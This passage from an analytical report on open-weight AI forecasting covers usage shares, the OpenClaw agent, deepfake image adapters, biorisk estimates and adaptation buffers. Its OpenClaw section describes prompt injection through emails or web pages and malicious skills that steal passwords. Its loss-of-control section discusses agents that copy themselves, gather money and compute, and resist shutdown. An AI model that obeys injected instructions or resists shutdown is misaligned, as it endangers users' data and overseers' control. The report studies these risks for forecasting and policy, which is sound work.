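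Hugging Face says that the 200 most popular models account for 49.6% of all downloads. But Longpre and colleagues give exactly that percentage for the 2,875 models that were in the top 200 in at least one week of their data. Hugging Face's figure therefore appears to be a mistake, and the ecosystem is probably less concentrated than it suggests.

### Tokens and revenue

OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of open and closed models, publishes how many tokens each model processes. Token counts are closer to a measure of actual use than download counts are. In 2025, OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz studied 100 trillion tokens of this traffic. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* reports that closed models accounted for 70% of the tokens. The share from Chinese open models rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to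 a peak of nearly 30%, and averaged about 13%.

The proportions have since roughly reversed. The investor Tunguz found in 2026 that open-weight models processed 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that he could assign to a named open or closed model. But OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI use, and its customers are unusual. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use its data because the figures overrepresent models that are hard to get elsewhere. A customer who wants only Claude can buy it from Anthropic, and so has less reason to use OpenRouter than one who wants to compare five Chinese models.

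Other hosts also report heavy use. Cloutier and colleagues say that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice the daily volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March. OpenAI's volume had probably grown by August, and the March figure excludes ChatGPT, but Fireworks clearly serves far more than hobbyists.

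Closed models still bring in most of the revenue. Longpre and colleagues cite research by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, who found in 2025 that closed models had 80% of use and 95% of revenue. Customers therefore paid about 4.75 times as much per unit of use for closed models as for open ones, since (95/80) ÷ (5/20) = 4.75. Closed models processed 31% of the tokens in OpenRouter's 2026 traffic, and if the same price ratio applied, they would account for about 68% of the spending. A forecaster could therefore judge open models dominant or secondary, depending on whether they looked at tokens or spending.

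Large companies have been slow to adopt open models. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in late 2025 that open models had 11% of business use in its survey, down from 19% a year earlier. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in that result. But Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, commissioned a survey of 1,494 developers in May 2026, and Carey's *Mozilla Report* also found that businesses were still struggling to get open models into production. More than 30% of Fortune 500 companies have verified Hugging Face accounts, which shows little more than interest.

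Interest may be turning into use. Mozilla says that companies such as Microsoft and Uber are reconsidering their reliance on closed tools as their bills grow. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, use of the most popular open-weight models grew by more than 90% in June 2026 alone.

Open models can also affect people who never use them. Carey reports that the price of a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-4 fell from $20 to $0.40 in three years, and that Mozilla attributes this largely to open-weight releases. Better chips and algorithms must explain some of the fall, but closed developers also have to charge less when customers can use a similar open model instead. Open models' share of revenue doesn't measure this effect on prices.

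The history of R1 supports those who think closed products matter most. R1 matched the best closed model's scores, but Anthropic has still added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since it released its programming agent, Claude Code, to the general public in May 2025, four months after R1. Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They offer no data for this, and it can't be literally true, but Anthropic's sales are consistent with a weaker version of the claim.

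Cloutier and colleagues think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 are different because these models can do much of the work that Anthropic's customers pay for. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the researchers' own tests. The researchers still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it. If many customers feel the same, prices and market shares will change more slowly than benchmark scores.

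### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It is a free scaffold that runs on the user's own computer. Users send it requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and it can answer email, browse the web, edit files and run commands. Other people extend it by writing "skills", packages of instructions and code for particular jobs. Steinberger changed the name in January 2026 after Anthropic complained that it was too close to Claude, and changed it again three days later.

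By early March, OpenClaw had about 247,000 stars on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Stars work like bookmarks, so they measure attention rather than use, but few projects have ever received so many. Some people bought a small Apple computer just to run OpenClaw, as accountants once bought the Apple II for VisiCalc.

OpenClaw doesn't include a model, so users have to connect one. Steinberger recommended Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, partly because he thought it was better at resisting malicious instructions. Many users chose cheaper open-weight models such as Kimi K2.5, since an agent that works all day uses a lot of tokens.

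Open tools and open weights are therefore separate channels of diffusion, though an open tool is harder to restrict when open weights are also available. OpenClaw worked with Claude and GPT, so it would have spread even if nobody had published a model's weights, but the closed laboratories would then have kept some control over it. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting customers run OpenClaw on flat-rate Claude subscriptions and charged them by usage instead. Customers who disliked the change could switch to an open-weight model, which no developer could take away from them.

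Security problems appeared within weeks. At the end of January the security firm Censys found more than 21,000 copies of OpenClaw that anyone on the internet could reach. A flaw in the program let an attacker take control of a user's agent if the user clicked a malicious link. Steinberger's team fixed it, but skills were harder to police. Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills in OpenClaw's public directory and found that 341 were malicious, most of them designed to steal passwords and other data. Such agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. Both open and closed models have this weakness, but OpenClaw made it more serious by giving them access to people's private files.

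AI 2027 came closest to anticipating such a product. Its entry for mid-2025 describes personal assistants that can order a meal or update a spreadsheet but often bungle the job. In that scenario, companies advertise the agents, but unreliability limits their use. No well-known forecast seems to have predicted that one programmer's free project would lead tens of thousands of people to give an unreliable agent access to their email and passwords. The agent's capability was no surprise, since it came from models that the laboratories already sold, but forecasters missed what people were willing to do with it.

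OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026, and he said that an independent foundation would take over the project.

### Community image models and deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic artificial image or video of an identifiable person. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing adapted image models. Nearly all of them produced realistic pictures of a particular person. People downloaded the tagged models 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Some of the subjects were not famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

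Most of these models are adapters made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The original model's weights stay fixed, and the user trains a small set of extra weights on pictures of the person. Training can take as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which a keen video-game player might own.

Hawkins and colleagues also examined 15,349 versions of two open-weight image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, and labelled 2,083 as deepfake models, 96% of which depicted women. None of the descriptions they read mentioned the person's consent. Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, and by December 44% of new Flux adapters on the site were for deepfakes. Flux has more direct derivatives than any other model in Laufer and colleagues' data.

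A few enthusiasts uploaded many of the celebrity models. One user had uploaded 975 of them, although about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one. Tips on all these models came to about $1,500, so a forecaster who looked only for a business motive would have missed the people uploading them.

Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, so they inferred each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. About 15% of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy" and far fewer had an explicit tag, but uploaders had reason to be discreet because Civitai forbade sexual pictures of real people. The researchers could not count the images people made or the models they shared privately.

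Withdrawing models of real people proved difficult. Civitai banned them in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies, but in July the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

None of the leading laboratories' safety frameworks of the time set a threshold for sexual images of real people. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 covered hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and models that act on their own. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's covered mostly the same risks, but not persuasion. The laboratories wrote these frameworks for catastrophes and dealt with such images through ordinary usage rules and filters, so the omission doesn't show that they thought the harm would never happen. The harm was already well known by then. The research company Deeptrace had reported in 2019 that 96% of the deepfake videos it found online were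 pornographic.

But the frameworks were badly suited to catching harm that arose this way. They called for each laboratory to test its own models, usually before release. A test of the original Flux could not have found a model of a particular schoolteacher, because nobody had yet trained it on her photographs. Strangers made the dangerous part afterwards, and it was small and cheap. A tester could have found the danger only by asking what people would train the model to do, as OpenAI did a year later for biology and hacking with gpt-oss.

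Closed services can cause the same harm if their owners allow it. Around the start of 2026, users of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok produced very large numbers of sexualised images of real women. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a paper on the technologies behind such images, cites a news report that Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store. The owner of a closed service can respond to such pressure by changing the filters for every user at once, but nobody can do that for the adapters already on people's computers.

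### Main uses and secondary markets

In the history of personal computers, outsiders such as VisiCalc's creators found the uses that made people buy the machines. The evidence on open models matches that pattern only in part. OpenClaw and the deepfake models came from people with no connection to a leading laboratory and spread faster than the organisations responsible for safety could respond. Outsiders have also been active in robotics. Hugging Face counted 1,145 robotics data sets on its site in 2024 and 26,991 in 2025, when they became its largest category.

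Programming has been the most lucrative use so far. Outside companies such as Cursor helped develop it, but the largest revenue has gone to Anthropic, which made both the model and the leading tool. This had no equivalent in the early personal computer industry, where Intel made processors and other companies sold the best spreadsheets.

The supply of models is also concentrated. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* notes that many more organisations released open models in 2025, yet fine-tuning became more concentrated on models from five developers: Alibaba, Meta, Mistral, Google and DeepSeek. In this respect, the open ecosystem consists of many people modifying the products of a few big developers.

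However, those developers' customers can easily switch to other models. Meta's models accounted for 37% of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025, but a year later they had dropped out of the monthly top ten. An adapter made for Llama won't work on Qwen, but its owner can usually train a new one cheaply. Forecasters therefore can't predict what the ecosystem will do from any one supplier's plans, even if most people use that supplier's models at the time.

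RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026) points out that open-source software has led in some fields, such as web servers and programming languages, and followed in others, such as operating systems and mobile phones. It places AI models in the second group. But Linux and Android both started behind closed competitors and now run most of the world's servers and phones, so followers can reach more people than leaders. Google still makes a great deal of money from phones that run Android.

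Forecasts of the laboratories' revenue can reasonably start from a few companies' products, if they allow for pressure on prices. Forecasting misuse or everyday use is harder because it requires predicting what strangers will do with a model after its release. The deepfake models show that this is sometimes possible. Anyone who knew in 2022 what people already used deepfakes for, and saw how cheap it was becoming to adapt Stable Diffusion, could have predicted most of what followed.

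## Risk estimates that include open release

Forecasting misuse requires estimating how many people would attempt it, how many of them have the model, how much it helps them, and how often safeguards and other defences stop them. Open release changes some of these factors much more than others.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that *N* = 20 people a year attempt some kind of attack. Each has a *p*₀ = 0.1% chance of success with existing tools and a *p*₁ = 1% chance with the help of a new model. Outside defences, such as policing and checks on who buys dangerous materials, stop a share *d* = 50% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If a share *h* of the attackers get useful help from the model, the expected number of successful attacks per year is

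*N*(1 − *d*)[*p*₀ + *h*(*p*₁ − *p*₀)].

A laboratory releases the model as a closed service. About 80% of the attackers could use it, but its safeguards stop 95% of those, so *h* is 4% and the expected number of attacks is 0.014 a year, or one every 74 years. Four months later, another company publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The same 80% can run it, and they switch the safeguards off. This raises *h* to 80% and the expected number of attacks to 0.082 a year, or one every 12 years.

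The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Attacks per year, closed model only | Attacks per year, after the open release | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.014 | 0.082 | 6.0 times |
| Twice as many attackers | 0.027 | 0.164 | 6.0 times |
| Outside defences stop 90% | 0.003 | 0.016 | 6.0 times |
| Closed safeguards stop only 50% | 0.046 | 0.082 | 1.8 times |
| The model raises success only to 0.2% | 0.010 | 0.018 | 1.7 times |
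| Existing tools already give 0.8% | 0.081 | 0.096 | 1.2 times |

Open release multiplies the risk by a factor that depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work and how much the model adds to existing tools. The number of attackers and the strength of outside defences change the size of the risk but not this factor. Open release adds more risk when the closed model's safeguards are better, so a forecaster who trusts a laboratory's safeguards has more reason to pay attention to open models than one who thinks the safeguards are useless.

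The length of the lag affects the expected number of attacks only in the first twelve months, when a four-month lag gives 0.059 and an eight-month lag gives 0.036. In every later year, the expected number is 0.082 for both lags, unless defences improve.

### A model of lone attackers

Righetti (2025) made a similar calculation with real estimates in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. The model covers individuals or groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. It multiplies six inputs: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who could also manage the practical side without being stopped, the share who would try, the chance that the release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

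Righetti then supposed that AI let an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering make a virus as complex as influenza, and could also help plan the attack. The estimated annual chance of such an epidemic rose from 0.15% to 1.0%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the work gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

AI help also changes who poses the risk. Multiplying Righetti's central estimates shows that without AI help, people with doctorates in laboratory biology account for about 70% of the risk, although there are only about 150,000 of them. With AI help, people without such doctorates account for more than 80%. A closed model's safeguards are better able to stop these people than experts, who can often do without the model.

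Righetti's calculation does not account for model access or safeguards. The higher figure assumes no further precautions, so it fits a world with a capable open-weight model better than one where the capability is available only through a well-guarded closed service.

### Expert forecasts of biological risk

The largest survey of expert opinion on this subject comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then asked how that estimate would change under various assumptions about AI.

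| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but two sets of safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

The study's abstract gives the 1.5% and 0.4% estimates but omits the 1.25%, so readers could easily compare 0.4% with 1.5% when the right comparison is with 1.25%. Measured from 1.25%, the safeguards remove nearly nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline.

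The 0.4% estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* assumes two safeguards. One is a legal duty for companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders. The other combines protection against tricks for getting around refusals with a requirement that frontier models be proprietary, with closed weights. The estimate therefore describes a world without frontier open-weight models. Because it also assumes DNA screening, it doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from closed weights. A forecaster who expects open releases to continue needs a figure above 0.4%, and how far above depends mostly on how well screening would work by itself.

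Most of the experts expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but OpenAI's closed model o3 had matched the top virologists on the test by April 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a similar test, which measured practical laboratory knowledge, and that open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well.

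Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Once an open-weight model reaches the same level of capability, a novice can avoid those safeguards by using it instead.

### A laboratory trial

A model's good test scores may not mean that a novice using it can do the laboratory work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) recommends studying the whole chain of an attack, including access to materials, specialised skills and laboratories, rather than only the information a model can provide. In mid-2025, the non-profit Active Site tested part of that chain by giving 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some novices had only the internet, while others also had language models, some with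 their biological safeguards removed.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the outcome. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with AI would complete all three main tasks. In fact, 6.6% of the internet-only group and 5.2% of the AI group did, and the difference was not statistically significant. Among the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, the median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. An outbreak, whether accidental or deliberate, counted as large if it killed 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage.

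Because some of the models would no longer refuse, the trial is fairly good evidence of how much an open-weight model of similar ability would have helped a novice. It is weaker evidence about late 2026, when the best open-weight models are much more capable. The forecasters said they would put the outbreak risk at 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. A fivefold increase in novices' success would thus only about double their estimate, presumably because an attacker faces other obstacles.

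Before the results, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. A few months of lag would make a much smaller difference.

### How many people would try

Kokotajlo based his expectation of no engineered pandemic before 2028 partly on the number of potential attackers. In the comments on *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”*, he said he would become much more concerned if shown, for example, ten groups that wanted to build such a virus and lacked only the know-how a language model could supply. But if some groups in the past decade or two had both the expertise and the motive and did nothing, something other than expertise must have held them back, and a more helpful model might not change that.

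Dickson argues that open models reach a much wider variety of people, including many with bad intentions. A government that could never train a frontier model could still combine an open one with its existing weapons programmes and hackers. This doesn't fully answer Kokotajlo, because giving more people a model doesn't give them a reason to start a pandemic, and governments already employ biologists.

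The historical record mostly supports Kokotajlo on motive. No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic. Righetti cites evidence that al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person, such as anthrax and chemicals. Righetti also cites a database with only about two cases in which someone with a science degree might have chosen an epidemic agent instead. But experts Righetti interviewed said the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the American bomber Ted Kaczynski might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been available to them.

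The record may also be badly incomplete. The United States has had about eight public cases involving ricin this century, roughly one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use the poison. If attempts at epidemics are hidden to the same degree, a forecast based on public cases would be too low by a factor of 30.

Even a very rare motive can matter when many more people are able to act on it. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could make and release a virus without AI help, and 981,000 could with it. Righetti's central estimate is that 0.03 per million science graduates would try each year, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. Righetti doubles this rate when AI help is available, since people are more likely to attempt something that looks feasible.

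Two kinds of evidence would do most to settle the dispute. The first is more trials like Active Site's, with current open-weight models and tasks that cover more of the work. If novices still fail, models can't yet make up for their lack of expertise. If they succeed easily, Kokotajlo would have to rely on motive or on later obstacles. The second is what police and intelligence agencies know about failed and abandoned plots. They could compare the number of people who wanted to cause an epidemic but gave up for lack of skill with the number who had the skill and the motive but gave up for another reason. Righetti thinks governments with access to private information have better options for reducing this uncertainty than outside researchers do.

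A first AI-enabled terrorist attack would also provide evidence. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* makes nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may happen and examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute. Investigators would need to find out which model the attackers used and what it added. If the attackers had used an open-weight model only for things they could have found in a textbook, the attack would provide little evidence about open release.

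### Loss of control in open models

Dickson also argues, in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, that many people will run powerful open models with few precautions. This argument doesn't depend on malice. Some people may hand control to the AI as an experiment, and others may let it trade or hack to make money for them.

This risk depends on how many people run capable agents carelessly, and far more people do that than want to start a pandemic. OpenClaw's early users show how readily people give an unreliable agent access to their email and passwords. But carelessness can lead to an embarrassing or expensive failure without an AI system escaping human direction, so OpenClaw supports Dickson's claim about behaviour more than his claim about catastrophe.

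Kokotajlo argues that by the time such models were public, far stronger systems would protect people. This works if an escaped system is dangerous only when it is more capable than the systems defending against it. But if any system that reaches a certain level of ability can do irreparable damage, each additional person who runs such a system adds risk, however good the frontier models are.

Evidence about loss of control in open models should come from real-world incidents and from controlled tests of whether open-weight agents can copy themselves, obtain money and computing power, and resist being shut down. The tests should include agents whose users have removed all restrictions, because a supervised closed model is a poor guide to how those agents would behave. Until such evidence exists, forecasters can reasonably estimate this risk separately from deliberate misuse, with a very wide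 range.

### Marginal risk

Critics of open release sometimes show that a model can give dangerous information but don't check whether a search engine would have given it too. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) propose judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond existing tools or closed models. In the invented example, marginal risk is the part of the risk that depends on *p*₁ − *p*₀.

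Kapoor and colleagues use a six-step method to assess the risk that open models add. The analyst first names the threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk that already exists without open models and the existing defences against it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily new defences could deal with the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six of the studies were incomplete.

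They also assessed two cases themselves. They found low marginal risk in 2024 from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had other tools, defenders could use AI too, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. They found considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without consent, because an adapted open model made it much easier for a non-expert to produce pictures of a particular person, and good defences were hard to find.

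The conclusion about software flaws depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Epoch AI has since used GLM-5.3 to build attacks on Firefox, which is a good reason to repeat the analysis. Kapoor and colleagues expected marginal risk to change as models and defences improved, so these attacks are stronger evidence against relying on the old conclusion than against the method.

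Marginal risk is more useful to a company deciding whether to publish a model than to a forecaster. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and found that it added little to what those models could already do in biology, a result that contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. But a forecaster needs the total risk, which can rise considerably over many releases even if each developer accurately reports a low marginal risk. Similarly, in the last row of the invented table, open release adds only a fifth to a risk that existing tools have already made high.

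Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method also doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. Companies also lack an agreed point at which to stop. Tse and colleagues note that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models, which need a larger margin of safety because most protections on a running service disappear once the weights are public.

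### The lag as time to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, policy researcher Helen Toner proposes treating the time between an ability appearing in frontier models and becoming widely available as an "adaptation buffer", during which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner distinguishes between policies aimed at the frontier and policies aimed at a fixed level of ability. A government may be able to track the few companies that can afford the largest training runs. But to keep a fixed ability from spreading, it has to monitor more and more people as the ability gets cheaper, eventually inspecting home computers.

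Toner therefore wants governments to lengthen the buffer modestly and use it to prepare. They could support delaying the release of open equivalents, and better forecasts would help them start preparing earlier. For biology, preparation could include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many strains. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends reducing the harm from a given amount of diffusion instead of only trying to prevent it.

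AISI has applied this reasoning to hacking. It describes the lag of four to seven months as a window for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare, and warns that the window is short. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made a jump in hacking ability in April 2026. If the lag had stayed the same, the window for that jump would have closed between August and November, and GLM-5.3 arrived in that period.

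A buffer helps only if defenders finish their work before it ends. Suppose a hospital needs three months to test and install a software fix. With a four-month buffer, somebody else has to find the flaw and write the fix in the first month. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox used this kind of information. Anyone who measures the buffer should therefore count from the discovery of a capability to the day users install the protection, which can be long after a software company announces a fix.

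In the invented example, outside defences would have to stop about 92% of otherwise successful attacks, instead of 50%, to keep the risk after the open release as low as it was with the closed model alone. A few months might be enough for a software company to fix its most serious flaws, but that is very little time to pass a screening law or develop a vaccine.

Bengio and colleagues list ways to prevent attacks, keep essential services running and recover afterwards, such as dividing networks into separate parts and storing backups offline, but they find little evidence of how well these measures work against harm involving AI. Funding for such measures is also modest. AISI's grants for protecting society's systems total up to £4 million, whereas private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024.

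Toner accepts that the strategy might fail if AI advances very quickly or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes existing open models much better at hacking. She also excludes loss of control from the argument, because people have adapted to dangerous tools before but have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves.

### What openness does for defenders

Open-weight models help defenders too. A bank can use one to search its own code for flaws without sending the code to another company. Some safety research also requires access to the weights, including some work by AISI's Model Transparency team. Kapoor and colleagues add that scientists can repeat an experiment years later only if the same model is still available, and closed developers regularly retire theirs.

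Openness may also reduce the damage from a shared fault. If most hospitals depend on one closed model, a flaw in it could affect all of them at once. Kapoor and colleagues think open models can make systems more varied because people adapt the models in different ways. But most adaptations come from a few model families, so many may still share a weakness.

These benefits reduce the risk less if defenders could get equally good help from closed models. Large software companies often can, and Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos. Small charities, hospitals with strict privacy rules and researchers in countries that closed services don't cover may have no good alternative to open models. Open models could help these defenders a great deal, although attackers would gain access at the same time.

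### When open models change a forecast

Including open models should raise a risk forecast when it relies on a closed model's safeguards, the model gives attackers much more help than existing tools, and defenders can't prepare before an open equivalent arrives. The 0.4% estimate for biological risk is a clear case, because the safeguards it relies on include a requirement for closed weights.

Open release should leave a risk forecast roughly unchanged when people can already get most of the same help elsewhere, or when the harm requires abilities that only the newest frontier systems have. Some estimates already assume wide access. The 1.25% estimate, for example, assumes that AI has already enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, so a forecaster who raised the estimate because open models would give more people access would be counting the same risk twice.

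Including open models can lower a risk estimate if they help defenders more than attackers, or if the main danger is that too few people control AI. A company or government gains less power from a capability when its rivals and critics can run a similar model. This benefit also depends on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. A model good enough to protect a hospital's computers may be far too weak to help rivals and critics check a government with the world's best system.
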